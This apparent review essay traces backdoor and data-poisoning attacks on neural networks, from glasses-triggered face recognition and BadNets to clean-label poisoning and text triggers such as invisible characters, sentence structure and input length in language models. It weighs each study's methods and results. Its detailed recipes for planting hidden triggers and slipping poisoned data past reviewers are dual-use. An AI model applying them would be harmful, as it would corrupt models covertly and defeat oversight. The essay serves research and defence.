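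They held out each person in turn. To test Person 1 with the sunglasses, for example, they labelled the 20 sunglasses photos of the other four people with the target's name and added them to the training data, along with between 0 and 180 YouTube images overlaid with a faint digital copy of the same sunglasses. Then they checked whether the network would take Person 1 for the target. The network had never seen Person 1's face in training, so it could not succeed by memorising that face.

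With the sunglasses, the attack's success rate reached 100% for Persons 2 and 3 after 40 poisoned examples, 20 of each kind. For the other three people, it stayed below 100% even with 200. The attack worked less well with the reading glasses. Chen and colleagues could report only that its success rate was at least 20% for everyone after 80 examples. The attack worked on some photos taken almost from the side, although little more than one arm of the glasses was visible.

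Each of these percentages is based on five photos, so 20% means one photo. A trigger that works 60% of the time would succeed on all five photos in about one test in 13. Chen and colleagues regard even one working angle as a severe threat, because the attacker can choose how to stand. That is reasonable if the attacker can try the door repeatedly and nobody reviews the failed attempts.

When Chen and colleagues pasted the glasses onto the YouTube training images at full strength, success rates were generally higher, but the rate for Person 4 with the reading glasses was only 40% after 200 examples. Pretraining on clean data offered no clear protection. On VGG-Face, the success rate for Person 4 with the same glasses was 80% after 40 examples, and in the faint version of the attack, the rate for Person 5 was 100% after 20.

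The test also weakens the claim that the attack is hard to notice. Chen and colleagues found that the attacker needed real photos as well as edited ones, and the glasses are fully visible in the real photos. An insider would have to slip 20 pictures of four strangers, all wearing the same glasses, into the target's folder.

Another possible weakness is that the training and test photos showed the same glasses and came from the same small photo session, so the network could have learned something else the photos shared, such as the background. Chen and colleagues report that wrong triggers again scored 0%. That would rule this out if the wrong triggers were photos of people in other glasses taken under the same conditions, but they do not describe the wrong triggers in this part of the study.

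The single-photo attack again succeeded 100% of the time when it was repeated with the camera photos, but it was still tested on noisy copies of the chosen photo rather than on new photos of the same person.

### A larger test with everyday objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, described the 2017 camera results as "mixed" and ran a much larger test. They took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven off-the-shelf objects. They poisoned a quarter of the training photos and fine-tuned three pretrained networks, using each volunteer as the target in turn. The table gives the average attack success rates.

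| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

These figures are far more consistent than those for the five friends, but the attacker also had far more control. Wenger and colleagues found that 15–25% of the training data had to be poisoned for the attacks to work. The difference from 2017 is smaller in number of photos than in percentage. Wenger's team trained on 80% of their 535 clean photos, so a poisoning rate of 25% means about 140 poisoned photos. But there were only about 43 clean training photos per person, so the poisoned photos outnumbered the target's own by about three to one.

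A second experiment more closely resembled an attack by an insider with limited access. Wenger and colleagues added their ten volunteers to a collection of 65 public figures, chose a public figure as the target, and poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' photos. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape.

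Wenger and colleagues also trained networks using only digitally added sunglasses and bandanas, then tested them on people wearing the real objects, which worked about as well as the digital ones. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had to include real photos in the training data. They may have needed them because they were hiding the trigger. Their 2017 attack used faint glasses in a tiny share of the data, whereas Wenger and colleagues added the objects at full strength and tried poisoning rates of up to 40%.

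The earrings failed because they sit beside the face, and a network trained to tell faces apart makes little use of anything outside the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the attack's success rate on VGG16 rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, it fell from 99% to 81%. The failed backdoors were also easier to notice because they lowered clean accuracy, to 63% for earrings on DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues think that these networks linked the target's name to facial features in the poisoned photos instead of to the earrings or other triggers, and then misidentified ordinary people who had those features.

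Four detection methods published after 2017 also mostly missed the physical backdoors. Researchers have since designed methods specifically for wearable triggers, such as the one Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) present in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*.

### When other glasses work too

The 0% result in the wrong-trigger tests may not hold elsewhere. In a test reported in the supplement to the conference version of *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2021), Wenger and colleagues photographed people in 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves and masks. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time.

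The sunglasses backdoor looked much more precise at first, because only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set it off. Then the researchers noticed that three of their ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean photos. After they removed those three people and retrained the networks, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

If nobody in the clean data wears glasses, "any glasses" predicts the target's name just as well as "these glasses", so training does not push the network towards the narrower rule. Clean photos of people in other glasses do. A collection of 1,283 people from YouTube almost certainly contains many glasses-wearers, which could explain why Chen and colleagues never saw a false alarm. An attacker who cannot see the training data cannot know whether it includes such photos. Wenger and colleagues reduced the bandana's false alarms by adding correctly labelled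 photos of people in five other bandanas, but this requires the attacker to submit more photos.

### Difficult angles and light

Most of the volunteers in Wenger and colleagues' photos faced the camera in good light. Xue, He and colleagues (2021) came closest to repeating the 2017 test under harder conditions, in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*. They used images of 100 people from the same YouTube collection, fine-tuned a version of VGG-Face and included black-framed glasses among their triggers. Adding 50 poisoned photos to 10,000 clean ones was enough for a strong attack in easy conditions.

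The glasses worked 96% of the time in simple scenes, where the attacker faced the camera at a normal distance, but only 9% of the time in complex scenes, where angles, distances and lighting varied. When the trigger was a black square, success in complex scenes stayed low even with 100 poisoned examples.

Xue and colleagues raised the figure for the glasses from 9% to 79% by changing the poisoned photos during training. In every round, each photo had a 50% chance of being rotated, tilted, resized, brightened or darkened, or overlaid with noise. This teaches the network to respond to the glasses under many conditions, but it assumes the attacker controls training, which the 2017 attacker did not. An insider might get part of the same effect by submitting photos that already vary in these ways. The company might also produce it accidentally, since engineers often rotate and shift training images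 to improve accuracy. Xue and colleagues did not test either possibility.

In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) asked eight volunteers to hold a printed square next to their faces in front of a webcam. Other researchers had already planted a backdoor in the network by a different method. The printed square triggered the backdoor about as often as a digital copy in the same position, but the network's confidence was generally lower. This could make the attack fail against a door-entry system that rejects any match below 0.85, as the system in the 2017 tests did.

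Chen and colleagues found in their experiment with five friends that a digital copy of the glasses was not enough, and that the training data also needed pictures of people wearing them. More recent work on object detectors, which locate things such as cars or traffic signs in a picture, fits this finding. According to *BadDet+* (2026), Doan and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks with synthetic triggers transferred poorly to real traffic signs, and improved the attacks by adding photos of physical triggers to the training data. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger and trains on pictures of it from several viewpoints and at different sizes and positions.

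## What was new in 2017, and what was not

The attacks that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017 as "a new type of attacks, called backdoor attacks" were not literally new. Four months earlier, another group had described pairing a secret trigger with an output chosen by the attacker. Others did so at about the same time, and a version of the idea dates from 2013. The paper's narrower claims, about how little an attacker needs to know and control, are more defensible.

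### Attackers who control the training

*You Are the Trigger*, a study of backdoors in speech models by Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), credits Arturo Geigel's 2013 work with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network. A particular input sequence activated a malicious payload stored in the weights. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, explains that Geigel's attacker intercepts the training and gives the network a special structure so that it can produce encoded commands for a computer. This attack already pairs a trigger with a chosen output, though the output is a command rather than a wrong label. It also requires a lot of access to the network and its training. Geigel's later doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, describes a harder case in which the attacker, unlike in the earlier work, "does not control most of the environment".

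*BadNets*, which Gu and colleagues released in August 2017, is much closer to the face-recognition attack. It already contains the terms "backdoor trigger" and "attacker-chosen output", and its formal definition is more general than the one Chen and colleagues gave in December. A function P marks each input as triggered, P(x) = 1, or not, P(x) = 0. For every triggered input, the backdoored network must output l(x), a label that the attacker has chosen and that an honestly trained network would not give. This label can vary with the input, whereas Chen and colleagues allow only one target label, which is the special case l(x) = yᵗ.

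Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. In one set of attacks, the trigger made the network classify one digit as another, and they tried all 90 combinations. With the single pixel, these attacks failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images and raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another attack, the trigger raised the predicted digit by one, so the network classified a 3 with the bright pixel as a 4. This worked on more than 99% of images.

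That corner is always dark in the clean images, so ordinary digits could not set off the backdoor by accident. But this choice does not show whether a different mark in the same corner would also have worked. Chen and colleagues checked this for glasses in their wrong-trigger tests.

A more realistic test used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. Gu and colleagues added a yellow square or an image of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, to pictures of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs.

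| Trigger | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | – | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The BadNets researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

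Gu and colleagues also considered a customer who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, using clean data and retraining only the upper layers. When the trigger was present, the adapted network's accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for one adapted from a clean network. If the attacker first multiplied the weights leading into the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. Because the Swedish network has different labels, the trigger only makes it less accurate and no longer produces a particular answer that the attacker chose.

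### Attackers who alter a finished model

In the 2017 conference paper *Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and Wang attack the pretrained components that developers assemble into larger systems. They define a backdoor as a pair (x*, y*), where x* is a trigger input and y* is the class the attacker wants for it. Since x* is one particular image, their attack resembles the single-photo attack more than the glasses attack.

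To plant the backdoor, the attacker looks for weights that strongly affect the answer on x* but hardly affect the answers on other images, then shifts each one slightly and repeats until the answer on x* changes. Ji and colleagues tested this on a system that classifies skin lesions, making it label a chosen malignant lesion as benign. Changing 4.27% of the parameters, each by no more than 0.001, succeeded up to 95% of the time. If the developer then retrained the whole system instead of just the final classifier, changes of that size worked only about half the time, but changes of 0.01 still worked every time. The attacker doesn't need to know how the developer will build the rest of the system, but does need some of its training data. Ji and colleagues gave their attacker half of that data in most tests and a fifth in the hardest.

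Liu, Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker has no training data. They presented their attack at a conference in February 2018, but Chen and colleagues had already cited it as a 2017 work. The attacker downloads a published network, alters it and republishes it. To make the trigger, the attacker picks a shape, such as a small square, and a neuron that pixels in that area can easily influence. A search then adjusts the pixels inside the shape until the neuron responds strongly. In one face-recognition example, the neuron's value rose from 0 to 107.

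To retrain the network without the original photos, Liu and colleagues start with an average face and adjust it until the network confidently assigns it to a particular person, then repeat this for every name. Most of these images look nothing like the people, but they work as substitutes. The attacker then retrains the upper layers on two copies of each image. The plain copy is labeled with that person's name, and the copy with the trigger is labeled with the target's name.

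The trigger worked on 95.5% of faces from the network's original data and on all faces from elsewhere, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The same method worked on networks for speech, age estimation and simulated driving, and on a sentence classifier, where a sequence of five words caused 90.8% of the original test sentences to be classified as positive. Generating the substitute faces alone took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, although Liu and colleagues say the whole attack takes less than a day.

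In this attack, the attacker chooses the trigger's shape but has to calculate its contents from the network. Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo hardly worked, because it affected many neurons slightly and none strongly. A pair of glasses from a shop would probably have the same problem.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Attacker-chosen output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geigel (2013) | The training and most of its environment | An input sequence | Encoded commands |
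| Gu and colleagues | The whole training process | Any mark on the image | A label, which may depend on the input |
| Ji and colleagues | A pretrained component, plus some training data | One chosen image | One label |
| Liu and colleagues | A finished model, without its training data | A pattern calculated from the model | A label or a steering error |
| Chen and colleagues | A few training examples and their labels | One photo, a pattern or an accessory | One label |

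### Which of the "firsts" hold

Chen and colleagues describe three papers as concurrent and independent work that relies on stronger assumptions than theirs: *BadNets*, the Trojaning attack paper, and *Neural Trojans* (2017) by Liu, Xie and Srivastava, which considers a designer who uses a network trained elsewhere. They do not cite Geigel or Ji and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues' claim to make the weakest assumptions about the attacker is sound, and it seems to me the paper's main contribution. The attacker in *BadNets* has full control of the training, though Gu and colleagues used only some of that control. They added altered and relabelled images to the training set, and did not use the network to design the trigger. But they made these images from the victim's own training data, and in some of the digit attacks they also had to adjust training settings, such as the step size, before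 the network would learn properly. An insider who can only submit photos has no access to the training data or settings. Chen and colleagues showed that the attack still works under these limits, although their attacker did have other images from the same collection.

The claim about needing few examples also holds, but the contrast with *BadNets* is less informative than it looks. Gu and colleagues reported results for digit training sets with 10%, 33% and 50% poisoned images. Chen and colleagues added 57 photos to about 600,000, a rate roughly a thousand times lower than the lowest of these. However, an attacker who runs the training has little reason to use fewer poisoned images, and an experiment that stops at 10% can't show how few would have been enough.

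*Neural Trojans* may also have a claim to being first. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (2020) credits "Liu et al." in 2017 with finding that mixing a few malicious samples with a trigger pattern into the training data can plant hidden behaviour. Two of the papers fit that name, but the description fits *Neural Trojans* better because the attacker in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* does not have the original training data.

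Chen and colleagues say they were the first to create physical backdoors through data poisoning "without touching the training process". The claim depends on that last phrase, because Gu and colleagues had already used a Post-it note on a stop sign in *BadNets*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but object that the attacker in *BadNets* controls both the model and the data. Gu and colleagues did assume such an attacker, but their account of how they made the traffic-sign backdoor mentions only altered pictures and labels, so the two attacks differ more in the access they assume than in the method they use. I would give the two groups joint credit for physical triggers. Gu and colleagues demonstrated one first, with a photo of one sign, and Chen and colleagues tested them more thoroughly, with 50 photos of five people and uneven results.

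### The problem of the wrong labels

The main objection to the 2017 attack is that a reviewer can spot the false labels, no matter how faint the trigger glasses are. This matters less for *BadNets*, where the attacker runs the training and nobody else has to see the poisoned data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, raised this objection against most earlier attacks. They added that control over labels makes some attacks almost trivial, because the attacker can add the target photo with a false label, much as in the 2017 paper's single-photo attack.

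Their own attack uses only images that a reviewer would label correctly. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a certain photo of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photo of a dog, b, and looks for a poisoned image p:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes for image x. The first term is small when the network represents x almost as it represents the fish, and the second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the dog. β sets the weight of the second term.

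The search alternates between two steps. The first changes the pixels to bring f(x) closer to f(t), giving an image x̂. The second pulls x̂ back towards the dog photo b, using x = (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ), where λ is the step size. If a pixel is 100 in the dog photo, the first step moves it to 110, and λβ is 0.25, the second step sets it to (110 + 25)/1.25 = 108. After many rounds, the image still looks like a dog to a person, and a reviewer will label it "dog". Training on that label shifts the boundary between dogs and fish so that the poisoned image falls on the dog side, and the nearby fish tends to end up there too.

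Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer on 900 photos of dogs and 900 of fish. They targeted each of 1,099 test photos separately, using one poisoned image per target, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy on other photos fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They note that the perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit them all.

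The attack was much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers. In an example with a poisoned frog and a target airplane, the lower layers adapted until the network again represented the frog like other frogs, while the airplane's representation stayed where it was. So they poisoned 50 different photos, blending the target into each at 30% opacity. The network then classified a target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It classified target airplanes as frogs 53% of the time when the airplanes were picked at random, and 70% of the time when the attacker picked ones that were hard for the clean network to classify.

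This only partly answers the objection. *Poison Frogs!* has no trigger, and each attack works on one photo chosen in advance, so 50 images achieve much less than the 57 that let almost any face in the tests pass as the target. The attacker must also know the network and its parameters, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacker knew neither. But nobody has to alter the target photo or wear anything. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a staffed security desk, where a guard might notice a strange accessory.

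Turner, Tsipras and Madry later combined correct labels with a real trigger. At the door company, this would mean adding photos of the director wearing the purple glasses. The network may learn little about the glasses from such photos, because it can already recognise the director's face. Turner and colleagues therefore altered images of the target class to make their usual features harder to learn from, then added the trigger, so that the network would rely more on the trigger. A reviewer checking names against faces would find nothing wrong. The objection therefore applies to the 2017 attack as Chen and colleagues carried it out, but a backdoor does not require false labels.

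### How later authors divide the credit

Later authors disagree about who came first. Shafahi and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with an attack that needs only about 50 examples, and Gu and colleagues with using mislabelled images to make a network associate a pattern with a class. That seems a fair division of credit. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* starts with "Liu et al.". Krčo and colleagues put Geigel first, then cite Gu, Chen, Liu and Ji together as showing that backdoors can be planted.

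In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues claim the first physical backdoor attack on traffic-sign detection. This does not conflict with the claim about glasses because it covers only traffic-sign detection. They also say that "Liu et al." studied only fully outsourced training. If they mean the Trojaning attack, this is incomplete, because its conference version includes a test in which a user retrains a backdoored age-estimation network to recognise gender. The retrained network was right on 76.2% of ordinary photos and 56.0% of photos with the trigger.

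Later papers that cite the 2017 paper don't always use its method. Krčo and colleagues cite it, but their attacker fine-tunes a speech model directly, first to make it better at telling speakers apart and then to link one person's voice to a chosen output. This attacker is closer to the dishonest supplier in *BadNets* than to an insider with a few photos.

The faint blending in *Poison Frogs!* is more likely to have been inherited from the 2017 paper. Its formula, γt + (1 − γ)b, is the 2017 blending formula with a target photo in place of the pattern, and Shafahi and colleagues name Chen and colleagues as earlier users of the technique. Unlike the 2017 attack, *Poison Frogs!* blends only the training images and leaves the target photo unchanged at test time.

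## What can serve as a trigger in text

The 2017 blending formula can add a cartoon to a photo at 2% strength because pixel values are numbers that can change slightly. The formula has no direct use in text because words can't be blended this way. An attacker can replace "good" with "great" or "umbrella", but no word lies 2% of the way from "good" to either one. If the attacker simply inserts an odd word, anyone who reads the sentence can see it.

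Someone who poisons a language model's training data submits text, so they usually can't blend two words. A program could blend the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but a point halfway between two embeddings usually matches no word.

*BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020), a study of backdoors in text classifiers and translation models, describes other difficulties. A small edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "not" becomes "knot". Gu and colleagues could put their bright pixel in a corner of the image that was always dark, but a sentence has no equivalent place, and it is hard to tell which of its words matter least. Language networks are also sensitive to word order, so the position of a trigger matters more than it does in a photo.

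Text is easier to attack than images in one respect. Lighting can change how a physical trigger appears on camera, but a sentence typed into a website reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker typed it.

### A sentence in a film review

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used an ordinary sentence as the trigger rather than odd words. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, call this the first study specifically of backdoors in text. The shortest trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", which would not stand out in a film review. The classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and the attacker wants it to label any negative review containing the trigger as positive.

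The classifier was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. At word t, it updates each number in the memory as follows:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

Here gₜ is new information from the current word. The values fₜ and iₜ, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory stays and how much new information enters. If fₜ stays close to 1 for the rest of the review, a sentence in the middle can still affect the final result. Dai and Chen used a version that reads the text in both directions.

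They took 20,000 IMDB film reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. They picked between 50 and 500 negative training reviews, inserted the trigger sentence at a random point in each, changed the label to positive and added the altered reviews to the training data. To measure success, they inserted the same sentence into 300 test reviews. The table shows average attack success rates over five runs.

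| Trigger length | 50 poisoned reviews (0.5%) | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) | 500 (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 57.52% | 81.96% | 96.76% | 99.27% | 98.60% |
| 10 words | 72.59% | 90.29% | 98.15% | 99.07% | 99.73% |
| 15 words | 78.44% | 95.47% | 98.32% | 99.73% | 99.40% |

The abstract gives a success rate of around 95% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only the 15-word sentence achieved this. The five-word sentence needed twice as many poisoned reviews to do as well. Clean accuracy was 84.50% without poisoning and at least 83.49% with it.

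Some of these successes would probably have occurred without the backdoor. A classifier with 84.5% accuracy mislabels roughly 15% of negative reviews, if it errs equally often on positive ones, and with only two labels every such error counts as a success for the attacker. Dai and Chen don't report how many of the 300 reviews the clean network labelled positive, so the lowest figures in the table may overstate the attack's effect. The face-recognition tests hardly had this problem, because a misidentified face could be given any of 1,283 names.

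A poisoning rate of 1% is about a hundred times the rate in the glasses attack, but the two attacks use similar numbers of poisoned examples, 100 reviews and 57 photos. The reviews are harder to find by checking one label at a time. Half of the reviews are positive, so the 100 poisoned ones make up only about 2% of the examples with that label, while the 57 photos make up about 11% of an average target person's images.

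Dai and Chen cite the 2017 paper and closely follow its set-up. They use its terms "poisoning samples" and "backdoor instances", but write "trigger" instead of "key". As in the 2017 paper, the attacker may be an insider who doesn't know the network's design. In the notation of the 2017 definition, the key k is the sentence, the target label yᵗ is "positive", and Σ(k) is the set of negative reviews that contain the sentence.

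Dai and Chen give their attacker some of the training data, which the 2017 attacker never saw. This may help more than it seems to. If the original reviews stayed in the training set, as the paper's description suggests, the network was trained on pairs that the 2017 attacker could not make: the same review labelled negative without the extra sentence and positive with it. The sentence was the only difference between the two, so training would strongly encourage the network to link it to the positive label.

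The text trigger is also most visible in the training data, whereas the glasses were most visible during the attack. Chen and colleagues used faint glasses in the training photos and real ones in front of the camera. Dai and Chen inserted their sentence at random positions during training, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, so that the network would respond to it anywhere. In the attack, they placed it between two sentences, where it reads naturally. A user of the finished system would notice little, but someone checking the training data could find a remark about a 3D movie in the middle of an unrelated sentence. Dai and Chen report no wrong-trigger test, so a similar remark about a trip to the cinema might also have worked.

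### Triggers that keep the meaning

In *BadNL*, Xiaoyi Chen, Salem and colleagues looked for triggers that would leave a text's meaning intact. Xiaoyi Chen is not the Xinyun Chen of the 2017 paper, and *BadNL* builds on the work of Gu and colleagues rather than on that paper. They trained LSTMs on IMDB and Amazon reviews. They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained network that reads all the words of a text together, on SST-5, a collection of single sentences from film reviews.

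One of those sentences says that a film "manages to be original" although it copies many of its ideas. The table shows how each trigger would change the sentence and gives the attack success rates for triggers placed at the end of the text. Three of the triggers are simple changes made without regard to meaning, and the other four are meant to preserve it.

| Level | Trigger | Change to the sentence | Attack success rate |
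|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Misspelling | "ideas" becomes "ideal" | 92.3–99.8% |
| Character | Invisible character | "ideas" looks the same | 99.3–100% |
| Word | Fixed word | "ideas" becomes "first" | Almost 100% in most tests |
| Word | Blended word | "ideas" becomes "notions" | 95.3% on IMDB, almost 100% on SST-5 |
| Word | Rare synonym | "ideas" becomes "concepts" | 90.0–96.7% |
| Sentence | Fixed sentence | "practice makes perfect" replaces part of the text | Almost 100% |
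| Sentence | Rare tense | "manages" becomes "will have been managing" | 97.3% to nearly 100% |

Chen, Salem and colleagues obtained these rates by adding a poisoned copy of every clean training text, so half of the data was poisoned. On SST-5, they also looked for the smallest number of poisoned texts that would keep the success rate above 90%. This number was equal to 3% of the clean data for invisible characters, 4% for the rare tense and 6% for blended words. The simple triggers reached a 100% success rate with only 2%, so the hidden triggers needed somewhat more poisoned data.

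The character-level triggers exploit the model's dictionary. A misspelled word is often missing from the dictionary, and the model then replaces it with the placeholder it uses for all unknown words. An invisible character, such as a zero-width space, has the same effect without changing how the word looks on a screen. The network learns to link the placeholder to the target label. This probably makes the trigger less specific than it looks, since an accidental typo in the same position could produce the same placeholder.

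The blended word is the nearest thing in text to the 2017 blending formula. The attacker picks a hidden trigger word, such as "first". A language model suggests a word that would fit the sentence at the chosen place, and a program computes

e = λe₁ + (1 − λ)e₂

where e₁ is the embedding of the fitting word and e₂ that of the hidden one. Since no word sits exactly at e, the program picks a real word close to it with the same part of speech as the fitting word. It skips the two closest words, which are always the two it started with. The visible trigger differs from text to text, but its embedding always leans towards the hidden word.

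At λ = 1 the hidden word has no influence, and the success rate on IMDB fell to 50.3%, about chance for two labels. At λ = 0.25 the success rate was almost 100%, but the chosen words no longer fitted the sentence. Chen, Salem and colleagues chose λ = 0.5. In the 2017 paper's terms, this is a blend ratio of 0.5, far higher than the 0.02 to 0.2 that worked for the training photos.

The synonyms don't always mean the same thing as the words they replace. Chen, Salem and colleagues searched for them among words with similar embeddings, but words used in similar contexts can have similar embeddings even when their meanings differ. In their examples, "offers" became "denies" and "much" became "crowded".

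A trigger also works less well if clean texts often contain it. When the researchers replaced the rare tense with the present perfect, as in "has managed", attack success and clean accuracy on IMDB both fell by about 10%. The present perfect appears in 44% of IMDB reviews, and the true labels on those reviews weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's target label. On SST-5, where 5.3% of the sentences contain it, attack success fell by only 0.5%. The attacker therefore has to choose between a common form that works less well and a rare one, such as "will have been managing", that looks strange.

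Human ratings and an automatic similarity measure ranked triggers differently on how well they preserved meaning. Ten paid workers compared 700 pairs of clean and triggered texts and scored invisible characters highest, because the web page did not display those characters. The automatic measure ranked character-level triggers last, probably because it could not interpret the altered words. A human reviewer would therefore miss an invisible character, but a program that searches for non-printing characters should find it easily.

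### The translation test

Chen, Salem and colleagues then tried the four meaning-preserving triggers on translation. They fine-tuned a pretrained English-to-German model on 4,562,102 sentence pairs plus 4,562 to 45,621 poisoned pairs (0.1% to 1%). Each poisoned pair had a trigger in the English sentence, and its German side was a normal translation followed by an extra sentence that was the same in every pair.

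An attack counted as successful only if the whole extra sentence appeared in the model's output. Invisible characters, blended words and the rare tense all succeeded more than 90% of the time, while rare synonyms did so 73% of the time. Translation quality on clean sentences fell by less than 0.2 points on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation.

The attacks worked well at poisoning rates above 0.6%, or about 27,000 sentence pairs. That is a lot for one insider to slip in, but the researchers did not need to keep the number low.

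The 2017 formula requires the output to equal yᵗ. To cover this attack, it must instead require the output to contain yᵗ, because the rest of a translation varies with its source.

### When no particular word is the trigger

Anyone who searches the training data for repeated phrases can find a trigger that is a fixed sentence, so Qi and colleagues instead used sentence structure alone. They analysed the grammar of the training sentences and considered twenty structures that their paraphrasing software could produce. They chose the rarest in the data, a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb.

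The software turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Qi and colleagues discarded rewrites that repeated words or that a language model rated as very improbable, and gave the rest the target label. At test time, the attacker runs a new text through the same software.

On BERT, the attack succeeded 98.18% of the time in classifying film reviews, 99.19% in detecting offensive language and 99.92% in sorting news by topic. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. The poisoning rate was 20%, far higher than Dai and Chen's, but Qi and colleagues chose it to maximise success while keeping the loss of clean accuracy below two points, so a lower rate might have been enough. They suspect that the network needs more examples to learn an abstract feature than a fixed word.

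An LSTM was a little harder to attack, with an attack success rate of 93.08% on film reviews. To find out why, Qi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise rewritten sentences from each network's internal values. The classifier was right 78.4% of the time for the LSTM and 96.58% for BERT. This suggests that networks become more vulnerable to such attacks as they get better at representing grammar.

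Qi and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the poisoned texts. For each kind of trigger, they mixed 40 poisoned texts with 160 normal film reviews, and three annotators voted on whether a person had written each text or a machine had altered it. The researchers scored the votes with F1, which is 100 if the annotators flag every poisoned text and nothing else.

| Trigger | F1 for finding poisoned texts |
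|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 86.77 |
| Inserted nonsense word | 72.50 |
| Rewritten sentence structure | 9.90 |

The neutral sentence, which Dai and Chen had chosen partly for stealth, was the easiest to find. The test probably exaggerates how easy it is to find, because an annotator who sees the same sentence in 40 of 200 texts can spot it more easily than a moderator looking for 100 copies among 10,000 reviews. The test also covers only the wording of the texts, and a reviewer who checked the labels could still catch a scathing review marked "positive".

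The 2017 definition covers this attack, with the structure as the key and all sentences with that structure as Σ(k). But Σ(k) now includes sentences that have the structure without having been rewritten. Only 0.01% of the film reviews had the chosen structure, which is why clean accuracy stayed high. Sentences that open with "when" or "if" are common in ordinary writing, so ordinary emails would probably trigger the same backdoor in an email filter. Qi and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they tried the most common structure, found in 32.16% of the reviews. The attack success rate was 88.90% and clean accuracy was 86.64%, compared with 96.94% and 90.35% for the rarest structure.

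Writing style can also serve as a trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites texts in the style of the Bible or of poetry and succeeds more than 90% of the time. Researchers still use the older triggers as standard test cases. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its defence against three attacks, whose triggers are rare words, a fixed phrase and Qi and colleagues' sentence structure.

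### Triggers that nobody inserts

In all of these attacks, the attacker puts the trigger into the input. Chen and colleagues described backdoor instances this way in 2017, as inputs that the adversary generates. Their formula doesn't require this, however, and it also covers several recent backdoors whose triggering inputs the adversary doesn't generate.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Current language models are transformers, which compare the tokens of a text with one another. This comparison ignores word order, so the model also needs each token's position. Length therefore affects the model's internal values, and training can link it to an output. The poisoned examples were ordinary texts of the trigger length with false labels.

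The simplest length trigger activates when the input has at least a set number of tokens. Others activate within a range of lengths or at one exact length. On a task with four news topics, all versions worked more than 96% of the time, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91.43%. A clean model already chose the target topic for 25% of these texts. Texts one token longer or shorter sometimes activated the exact-length version too.

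To identify the trigger, Wen and colleagues took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well short of a 90-token threshold, and changed only the position numbers. When they added 80 to every position, the model gave the target answer 24.2% of the time, its normal rate. When they multiplied every position by three, so that neighbouring tokens appeared to be three places apart, the rate rose to 100%. The backdoor therefore responds to the apparent distances between tokens, not the number of tokens.

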